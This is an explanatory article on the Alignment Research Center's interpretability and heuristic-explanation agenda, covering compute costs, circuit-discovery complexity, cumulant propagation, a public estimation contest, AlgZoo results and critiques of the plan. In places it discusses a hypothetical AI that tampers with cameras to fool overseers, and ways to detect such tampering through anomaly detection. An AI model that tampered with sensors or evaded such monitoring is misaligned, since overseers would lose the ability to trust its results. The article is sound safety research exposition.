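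Training didn't require separating the two reasons for predicting a face, so the compute used in training doesn't indicate how much is needed to separate them. An explainer could also use its compute on reasons the network never learned, as in the gravity example.

### What "proportional to training" leaves out

The formal claim limits how fast the compute needed to find an explanation may grow as models get larger. It doesn't rule out any finite amount of compute for a single training run, because any finite amount is some multiple of any other.

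The claim that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm also leaves out the work of inventing one. If a company changed its training method, researchers might have to design a new explaining algorithm, and the multiple could be different.

A search may still be practical if the computation it needs grows faster than the network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for mapping connections between the neurons of a language model. Its computation is proportional to L(L − 1)/2, the number of pairs among the L locations it examines. Ten locations form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so examining ten times as many locations takes 110 times as much computation. The computation needed for training can grow about as fast. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of weights, a model with ten times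 as many weights takes about 100 times as much computation to train. However, ARC needs much more than a map of connections, because a map doesn't show why the connected parts produce the behaviour.

### Explaining a model before its tasks are known

A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, which probably still takes most of the compute. Developers then adapt it to particular tasks in post-training. Matolcsi asked what the explainer should explain during pretraining, when the model doesn't yet have the task of guarding a diamond. He says ARC answered that it should explain why the model predicts text well. That explanation would have to be general enough for post-training to turn it easily into an explanation of any behaviour of interest, such as why the model's actions keep the diamond visible on camera.

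Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory. Pretraining gives a model abilities that a limited amount of post-training can adapt to many tasks, so perhaps the explanation could be adapted too. He still found the prospect very daunting. A specific reason for doubt is that even small changes to a model can need long explanations. Post-training changes a model relatively little, but it might connect two abilities that had never interacted before, like the two calculations in the four-squares example.

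Rare abilities are another concern. Suppose an ability improves the prediction of one word in a million by two bits. It lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 bits per word, which is easy to overlook. Over ten trillion words, though, it saves 20 million bits, so by surprise accounting even a million-bit explanation would be well worth having. The explainer would score better for finding this explanation, but only one word in a million would provide any evidence of what to look for.

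### A model whose training nobody watched

Companies often start from an already trained model rather than from random weights. Matolcsi imagined that ARC finishes its method, takes it to a company, and finds that the company is still post-training a base model from 2024. No explainer ran during that model's pretraining. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

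If pretraining cost $100 million and explaining costs as much as training, the company would have to spend another $200 million, half on training again and half on explaining. It would also have to wait for the new model, which might differ from the original. A company that had kept its data, random seed and settings could rerun the original training with an explainer attached. This would cost about the same but produce the same network, provided that the rerun reproduced every rounding error.

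Saved snapshots of the weights would take less computation to use but would be less informative. In a layer with a million weights, a simple training step changes the weights in a way that 2,000 numbers can describe. If two snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, describing all the steps between them takes two million numbers, twice as many as the layer has weights, so comparing the snapshots may not reveal that each step was simple. A company that builds on someone else's published weights may not even have the snapshots.

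A model might still be explainable without records of its training, since analysing finished weights is hopeless only in the worst case, when they have been obfuscated. But ARC's argument about how much compute the search needs relies on following training in small steps, so ARC would need a different argument for a model whose training wasn't recorded.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Interpretability researchers often do a related search in trained networks, looking for a circuit, which here means a small set of neurons responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this problem for multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of every transformer.

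One version of the search problem is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. If the circuit has to match the network on only one given input, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. If the circuit has to match on every possible input, even checking it is hard, because it might fail on only one of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. This version is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is larger than NP.

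Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow. It also remains hard if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size, or a method that is only usually right, in all five senses of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. They found similar results for choosing a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for choosing which neurons to overwrite with their values from another input.

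Some searches are easy. We can find neurons that respond strongly to one given list of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on both lists and looking at each neuron. It is also easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If we remove a million neurons one at a time, in any order, the behaviour is intact at the start and gone by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron destroys it. The neurons left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit. We can find such a point in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range.

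The resulting circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network that combines six parts by XOR. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, the parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The repeated parts cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The first five parts form a quasi-minimal circuit, and so do the first three. Removing any one of those three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ at once leaves the first part, which is enough by itself. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

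Hadad and colleagues also measured how much longer it takes to find circuits with stronger guarantees, using small image-recognition networks. They tested each candidate circuit either on sampled inputs or with a program that proves the circuit stays close to the full network throughout a small region of inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the search with sampling took 0.23 seconds on average, but only 46.5% of the circuits it found stayed close throughout the region. The search with proofs took 2,971 seconds, about 13,000 times as long, and all of its circuits stayed close. ARC doesn't require proofs, so this isn't an estimate of how long it would take to find heuristic explanations, but it does show how often a search that relies on sampling can return a circuit that fails on inputs very close to the tested ones.

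Searches that use little compute can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. For one method used on transformers, rewording the prompts was enough to cause this.

### Why hardness in general doesn't settle the matter

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Here, the method only needs to work on networks produced by training, which are a tiny share of all possible networks. Finding the best weights for even a very small network is NP-hard in general, yet gradient descent trains enormous networks well enough to be useful. Similarly, a method for finding explanations could work on trained networks and fail on most others.

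Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They cite methods that give conflicting results or find circuits that don't behave like the full network. This evidence is relevant but limited, because those methods analyse the weights after training, usually to find a small circuit, and their failures could be due to the methods rather than the networks.

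ARC also allows an explanation about as long as the network, whereas much of the proven difficulty comes from requiring the circuit to be small. Without that requirement, the whole network is always a sufficient circuit and takes no effort to find. But ARC needs more than a copy of the weights, so the results don't show whether the explanation it wants is hard or easy to find.

Extra information can make an otherwise hard check easy. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, considers the problem of checking whether a program would always make the same decisions without one of its inputs. This check is coNP-complete if the program is an arbitrary circuit. One of Simas's examples is a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of a picture, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test pictures, but 15 were necessary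 to reproduce its decisions on all 4.3 billion combinations of values.

Simas could establish this without trying every combination because the program was a decision tree. Each leaf covers a whole set of pictures, so comparing the leaves was enough. An explainer that runs alongside training might have similar help if it records structure as it forms. But Simas counts discovering and validating the structure as additional work, and that is most of the work ARC is concerned with.

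### Would other safety methods face the same problem?

Christiano's fallback argument is that if explanations are too hard to find, there may be no efficient test for tampering either, and that would be a problem for other approaches to alignment too. He illustrates the danger with prime numbers.

Suppose someone wants a prime below 1,000 and accepts any number above 1 in that range that passes Fermat's test for every base. All 168 primes in the range pass, and so does one other number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number picked at random from those that pass is prime more than 99% of the time. But if the number must also be a multiple of 3 greater than 3, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a prediction that cameras will show smiling people, and 561 corresponds to a plan to tamper with the cameras. Tampering might be rare among random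 plans but common among plans that also meet some difficult requirement.

The Rabin–Miller test uses the remainder 67 to show that 561 is composite, and the same remainder can appear during Fermat's test. Since 560 = 16 × 35, one can calculate 2⁵⁶⁰ by starting with 2³⁵ and squaring four times, which gives the remainders 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1 when divided by 561. Rabin–Miller therefore needs hardly any extra calculation, but someone has to know that the 67 shows 561 is composite.

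Another test, a randomised version of AKS, replaces the base with an expression containing an unknown X. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ have the same coefficients apart from multiples of n. The coefficient of X³ in (1 + X)⁵⁶¹ is 29,269,240, which leaves remainder 187 instead of 0 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime. In practice the test sets Xʳ equal to 1 for some small r, which keeps the expression short enough to calculate.

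Both tests are more complicated than Fermat's, so learning them from scratch could be much harder. Christiano would like a way to describe a better test as a modification of Fermat's, for example by pointing to the parts that should be randomised. If the modification took fewer parameters to describe than Fermat's test, a search might find the better test about as quickly as Fermat's. He thinks such a description is plausible, particularly for AKS, but one of the two searches could still be easier for gradient descent than the other.

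A reader of the post distinguished between an efficient test that might identify the mechanism behind each of a given model's outputs and an efficient algorithm that might produce such a test for any model. Developers need the algorithm, but for primes people have only the test.

Hidden structure can also affect a result without being visible in it. For example, a table can record which of three jobs each of three workers can do, with a random number where a worker can do a job and 0 where they can't. The table's determinant is a single number calculated from all its entries. Barring an unlikely coincidence, it is non-zero exactly when every worker can be given a different job, but it doesn't show which worker should do which job. ARC mentions this kind of calculation as a reason to doubt that a model's hidden structure must always be easy to detect.

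Without an efficient test for tampering, interpretability would fail just as training for honest answers would. Methods in which AI systems debate each other or help people to judge answers might produce systems that perform worse than their competitors. ARC suggests making sensors so hard to fool that tampering is harder than doing the task, but worries that only the physical strength of the defences would then hold back the most capable systems. Another suggestion is to look for signs that a system is deliberately trying to tamper, which might be detectable even if the predicted results are not.

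The fallback is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers a rival method because ARC's search might be impossible. It is a much weaker answer to the objection that the search could take too much computation, because running a test can take far less computation than finding an explanation. The example of 561 happens to support Christiano, since the 67 that shows the number is composite also helps to factor it. Subtracting 1 gives 66, which shares the factor 33 with 561, and 561 / 33 = 17. But most composite numbers fail Fermat's test. A computer can use that test to show that a number with several hundred digits isn't prime, although nobody may be able to find its factors.

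Detecting tampering could be similar. If finding explanations took 30 times as much compute as training, while a reliable test for tampering added only 10%, ARC's search would need too much compute and the other methods would not. Even if one argument showed that developers can find both the explanations and the test, the two could still need very different amounts of compute.

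## What has been explained so far, and at what cost?

ARC has matched or beaten sampling for several kinds of random object, including wide networks with random weights. It has also done so for two trained networks, the larger of which has 32 parameters, but none of its results explains a language model. No algorithm found advice while a network was training in any of these cases, so they don't test the claim that explaining a network takes no more compute than training it.

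ARC deliberately started with random networks, betting that it can first build good estimators for them and then work out how to adapt those estimators to each step of training. An estimator needs no advice when the weights are random, but the problem is still hard because the estimator has to be accurate for the particular weights it receives, not just for random networks in general.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

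ARC (2025) began by drawing k random directions in n-dimensional space and asking for the probability that another random direction, x, lies within 90 degrees of all of them. Each condition restricts x to half of the space, so presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ. The true answer depends on the angles between the k directions. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 0.1 or −0.1. If it is 0.1, x meets both conditions with a probability of 26.6%, rather than the 25% that independence would give.

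To find such corrections, ARC's estimator replaces each yes-or-no condition with a polynomial. Let z measure how far x points along one of the k directions, scaled so that z follows a standard bell curve. The condition is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Its best straight-line approximation is about 0.5 + 0.399z. Multiplying the lines for two directions and averaging over x gives 0.25 + 0.159 × 0.1 = 0.2659, which is correct to four decimal places.

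With more directions, the estimator multiplies in one condition at a time. Each multiplication makes the polynomial more complicated, so the estimator then replaces it with the best approximation of a fixed degree d. This degree is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples the budget would allow a sampler. With n = 100 dimensions and a budget of a million samples, d is 3. After the last direction, the estimator calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC says this method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

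ARC has extended the method to random logical formulas, to estimate what share of all settings of the variables satisfies a given formula. Suppose a formula has two conditions that each rule out an eighth of the settings. If we presume the conditions are independent, 76.6% of settings satisfy both. But if one condition requires "x or y or z" and the other requires "x or u or w", each fails only when x is false, so they fail together more often than independent conditions would, and 78.1% of settings satisfy both. If the second condition contains "not x" instead of "x", the two can never fail together, and only 75% of settings satisfy both. A long formula contains many such dependencies, and the estimator has to track the ones that matter.

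The permanent of a square table is a sum of products, one for each way of picking entries so that every row and column has exactly one. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. ARC lists tables of random +1s and −1s among the cases it has solved, but that case is almost trivial. Different products are uncorrelated, so the average product is nearly always extremely close to 0, and always guessing 0 is more accurate than any practical amount of sampling. ARC has since studied a harder kind of permanent, for which its method still does worse than sampling.

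Even for half-spaces, ARC has a general solution only when the directions are equally likely to point anywhere. It has solved some, but not all, cases in which certain directions are more likely than others. It also doesn't know how to handle directions that a learning algorithm has chosen, or whether an estimator would need advice for them.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In each layer, every unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate each output's average over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

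Wu and colleagues use a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics of random quantities. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, so they measure departures from that shape. They can also reflect connections that don't show up in covariances. For example, let A and B be independent fair coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and let C be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so each pair has a covariance of 0. But A × B × C is always 1, and so is their third-order cumulant.

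The method has four steps:

1. Record the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Calculate the cumulants of each unit's weighted sum. This needs no approximation beyond those already made.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the activation function, keeping only those up to some maximum order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then report the means of the outputs.

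The approximation is in step 3. Suppose two units have weighted sums with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, and K is 2, so the method treats the sums as following a bell curve. After ReLU, each unit has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The method approximates the new covariance by multiplying the old one by the average slope of ReLU at each unit. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so its average slope here is one half, and the estimate is 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258.

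The shortcut works because the covariance between two different units is usually small, around 0.06 in a network 256 units wide. It fails for a unit's variance (its covariance with itself), where it would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, and a wider network would not reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, and do something similar at higher orders. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the method's error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

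Dropping the cumulants above order K is a form of the presumption of independence. This assumption is good for random weights and gets better as the network gets wider.

### How it compares with sampling

A higher K gives a more accurate estimate of a wide network but takes more computation. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so with K = 3, doubling the width divides it by eight. But a network 256 units wide has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order and more than four billion fourth-order, counting each arrangement of the same units separately. Wu and colleagues found a factorised way to store the highest-order table, which reduces a third-order table to roughly the size of a covariance matrix and gives the same final estimate.

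Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of any fixed depth, the basic method at least matches sampling, up to a constant factor, once the network is wide enough. If the target squared error is 1/n² or smaller, the factorised method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend them.

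In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the advantage of the factorised methods over sampling depended heavily on depth. The estimates were checked by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the factorised methods were around 1,000 times better than sampling for the same compute, and with four they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. An improved form of sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, was at most about ten times better than ordinary sampling.

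Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight. The relative error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The method does badly in narrow networks, and raising K can make it worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

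These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well on running time, because operations that make up a small share of the arithmetic take most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect that better engineering would solve this.

The method's advantage is clearest for rare events, the case that matters most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to return 1 when its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. Their budget was equivalent to 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

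These were still random networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton have used both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods to study rare outputs of language models, but an estimate of how often an output occurs does not by itself explain the model.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. At each step they adjusted the narrower network's weights to lower the estimated difference between the two, without running either network on any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because the estimator has good guarantees only for random weights, and the narrower network's weights became less random with every step.

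### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these methods. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activity of each unit in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, entrants may use any method, including sampling. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, with a limit on how much it can gain by using less.

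| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Budget per network (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that this is about 1/15,000 of the computation the organisers used to calculate the reference answers.

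In the warm-up round, AIcrowd reported a squared error of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation (cumulant propagation with K = 2). The variance of the outputs was about 0.18, so plain sampling with the whole budget of about 65,000 runs would have an error of about 0.18/65,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 13 times smaller. But covariance propagation needs only about as much arithmetic as 500 runs, and sampling with 500 runs would have an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times larger than covariance propagation's. To win, a mechanistic method would have to use the rest of the budget to reduce its error.

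In Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), which was published before the final Phase 1 results were announced. ARC, however, had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

Entrants did try mechanistic methods. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) worked on making ARC's own approach usable in networks as deep as those of Phase 1. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses the fact that doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so the average output over all inputs is a known constant times the average over inputs of one fixed length. It approximates that second average by cubature, which averages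 a function over suitably chosen points.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. If the error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, this change makes it 512 times smaller for K = 3. The depth-to-width ratio is now the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. AIcrowd still expects 16 layers to be a challenge. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

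ARC awards separate prizes of $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, so a mechanistic entry could win one of these prizes without having the best score.

The Phase 1 result doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms, not the best ones entrants found. But it is a setback, because random networks are supposed to be the easy case, and sampling still did better at a depth of 32 layers.

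### One trained layer

ARC then studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the weights into the hidden layer are random and gradient descent trains the weights from the hidden layer to the output. ARC split the task into two problems. First, the estimator has to match sampling for every possible setting of the trained weights, given suitable advice. Second, an explaining algorithm has to find that advice from a full record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

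Cumulant propagation probably won't work for trained networks. With random weights, the effects of high-order cumulants are small and mostly cancel, so the estimator can leave them out. But training can produce weights that make these effects add up, and the largest cumulants may then be the ones left out.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs, and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the advice. The coefficients fit because the hidden layer is so wide. With 100 inputs and a million hidden units, the network has a million trained weights, and the advice may be up to a fixed multiple of that length. The table of third-degree coefficients also has a million entries (100³). ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn these tables while gradient descent trains the network, which would be the first real case of finding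 advice during training.

The unsolved part was how to use the advice. The network applies one more activation function after the polynomial, so the estimator needs the polynomial's variance and higher cumulants as well as its mean. Each of these is an infinite sum whose terms come from multiplying the tables together in different ways. The estimator can add up enough terms by brute force in the time allowed if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but if the layer is merely large, it needs faster ways to calculate the terms and a way to identify the negligible ones.

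ARC reported substantial progress on this in 2025, but no complete solution and no experiments. It thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because it would probably be complex. The setting is also narrow, since real networks have many layers and training changes all of them.

### From compact proofs to a heuristic estimate

For networks whose weights were all learned in training, people have so far found the explanations by hand. In an early example from 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, with support from ARC, trained a small transformer to output the largest of k numbers and tried to prove how accurate it was.

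The Alignment Research Center summarises the result as a trade-off between a proof's length and how much it proves. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes one line and is useless. The researchers constructed several proofs between these extremes. Proofs that used more of the network's structure were shorter for the same guarantee, or gave a better guarantee for the same length. This supports the idea that a short proof reflects understanding of the network.

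However, the guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, because a proof has to allow for the worst case of any interaction it doesn't calculate. If a proof leaves out 100 interactions, each of which could move a result up or down by 0.01, it has to allow for a total shift of 1. If the interactions are unrelated, their total is typically only about 0.1. With 10,000 interactions, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is 1. The gap widens as networks grow, even when the interactions have no structure.

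Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer. It roughly follows one of the proofs but estimates the leftover interactions instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were, which illustrates well why ARC gave up on proofs. But this compares heuristic estimates only with proofs, and guaranteeing a bound is harder than making an estimate.

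### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. It has analysed three of these networks in detail.

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
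| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Only in part |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network has two hidden units, and ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. In that version, one unit ends up with the second number minus the first, and the other with the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by 0. After the network reads 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, and it answers that the first number is smaller.

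The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't balance exactly. In each of several regions of the input space, it compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. In two of the regions, it is reliable only because the two multipliers are equal to within about one part in 2,000. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Getting that close by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

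ARC scored this explanation at about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for checking which multiple is larger in four other regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, so it considers the network fully understood.

This region-by-region method doesn't scale to long lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was about as good as one from sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it learned enough to hand-build an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

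In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, or 0 if every number was negative. Others combine to give the largest number when one particular position is left out. These maximums are useful for the task because, if each position is left out in turn, the smallest maximum is the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 5, the maximums are 9, 5 and 9, and the smallest is 5. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden units.

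That still doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. Most of its other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in its hand-built version. The descriptions of the five units are also only approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the approximation errors add up. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy based on its weights.

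Estimating this network's accuracy by sampling takes little computation. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. That is enough runs to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has publicly challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same amount of computation. A method could estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, so ARC suggests testing it on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

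## How has ARC judged its own progress?

Researchers at ARC have often written down what they expected, so their expectations can be compared with what happened. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano divided ARC's plan into three tasks: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reasons an explanation gives. He called all three very difficult, but expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. He thought the plan was most likely to fail at finding explanations. Even so, he intended to give that task closer to 30% of the research than 70%, because the search is much easier to discuss once people know exactly what they are searching for.

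### What became of the three tasks

The definition is still incomplete. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC's attempts at a formal language for heuristic arguments had not got very far, and that ARC had paused the project to focus on work more immediately relevant to neural networks. He found the task frightening because mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without anyone creating anything like a formal language for them.

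The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made less progress on checking, which is the basis of mechanistic anomaly detection, its plan for flagging outputs that look normal but arise for an unusual reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, reports that nobody has turned this plan into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. ARC credits the overview to Michael Winer, whom it lists as one of its five full-time researchers. Winer could not begin to describe how anomaly detection would work and did not think any of his colleagues could either, although many of them remain optimistic. ARC has mostly put the plan on hold while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

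In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC's ability to find explanations at all will probably be the fundamental bottleneck. His early forecast was therefore right about which part would be hardest, but too optimistic about the other two. It is less clear whether about 30% of ARC's research went into the search for explanations. Its work on random networks involves no search, because the estimators need no advice, but its work on small trained networks consisted largely of looking for explanations by hand.

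Christiano also listed what ARC would gain if the search for explanations failed but the rest of the plan worked. One gain was a precise goal for interpretability research and a way to measure progress toward it. He used this to answer the suspicion that ARC was hiding the whole difficulty of alignment inside the phrase "finding explanations". He argued that much of the usual difficulty is that people can't even define what they want. With a formal definition of an explanation, finding one would at least be a well-posed search problem, even if an intractable one. This answer depends on having the definition, so ARC has only partly been able to use it.

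### A departing researcher's verdict

Matolcsi writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that he worked at ARC for just over a year and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He says his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it about 0%.

He admitted that 0% might sound overconfident. But he said that if he had raised the figure only to avoid seeming overconfident, he would have talked himself into staying because the stakes were so high. Even a 1% chance of solving a large part of AI alignment could seem to outweigh almost anything else a researcher might do. His 0% therefore partly reflects his decision to trust his own judgement about where to work, and shouldn't be read as a precise estimate.

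Some of his objections were that parts of the plan might be impossible even in theory. Most were that the plan was extremely ambitious and that ARC had almost nothing yet, not even a specific idea of what the finished method would look like. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool (studying tiny networks) and another laying the road in New York (discussing how to use heuristic arguments that nobody yet knew how to write). He worried most about the problem of facts that a network absorbs from its data. He acknowledged that his colleagues were less pessimistic about both the rate of progress and how much work remained.

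Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce a useful technique by accident. He compared this to how mechanistic interpretability produced sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features. Most of ARC's daily work resembled ordinary interpretability research, so he wanted people to judge its results by the same standards. He also thought ARC deserved credit for having a plan for solving alignment, since most interpretability researchers don't have one.

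He said he would change his mind if ARC produced one method that could explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised", and would hope that the method could extend to realistic cases. Success on a single task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would also impress him, but he would want to examine the method before becoming much more optimistic. So far ARC has analysed three networks in detail, all by hand and on that one task, and has only partly explained the largest network.

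Christiano was not much more positive in 2026. He said ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC considers one 10-parameter network fully understood, so he presumably meant the whole collection, or explanations that an algorithm could find.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, one commenter claimed to have already passed this milestone with a tool that calculates the accuracy of AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights. For the 432-parameter network, the tool's figure and the sampled accuracy are both 0.953019. But the code is private, and an AI model wrote the summary of the results. A sampled accuracy based on a million runs is typically off by about 0.0002, so an independent calculation should not match it to six decimal places. The calculation may have used the same sample, in which case it would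 not be the kind of estimate ARC asked for.

### The case Hilton defends

ARC drew attention to Matolcsi's posts on its own website, and Jacob Hilton replied that they described the plan, the common objections and ARC's usual answers well. Three of the objections seemed most serious to him:

- An anomaly detector might raise false alarms about harmless outputs.
- An estimate of a very rare failure might get lost in the noise. If an estimator is typically off by one in a million, for example, it can't tell a failure rate of one in a billion from zero.
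- ARC has to deal with the facts that networks learn from data, which Hilton called a minefield.

Hilton said Christiano still seemed to think that ARC could resolve all three. Hilton based his own case for the research on a more limited goal, a formal framework that works for neural networks, rather than on the full plan or a lucky by-product. He expected the framework to be useful for the same reason people expect a complete human-readable account of a network to be useful. On this view, estimating rare failures and detecting anomalies are test cases that show what the framework might do, and ARC could replace them with others.

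The more limited goal avoids some objections but not the main ones. Hilton basically agreed with Matolcsi that explaining everything in a network seemed incredibly daunting, and he later agreed that no realistic use could avoid the problem of learned facts. He answered that ARC should identify concrete points of disagreement and test them, and described this as its main research focus at the time.

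He had already made a similar concession to Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had worked on the no-coincidence principle for graphs. Vaintrob thought heuristic arguments were useful but saw no strong evidence that a whole alignment plan should be built on them. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that simple grid-based programs like the Game of Life can lead to a theory of all physics. Such programs may well be useful to physicists without being the basis of physics. Vaintrob also wanted more experiments. For instance, ARC had no proposal for which quantities to treat as independent in the part of an image network that recognises the random texture of a cat's fur.

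Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began. He was comfortable defending the general search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but thought ARC had focused too much on a very specific version of it. He also accepted that ARC would look rather like Wolfram to many outsiders, though he hoped its claims were less overstated than Wolfram's.

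### A new target in 2025

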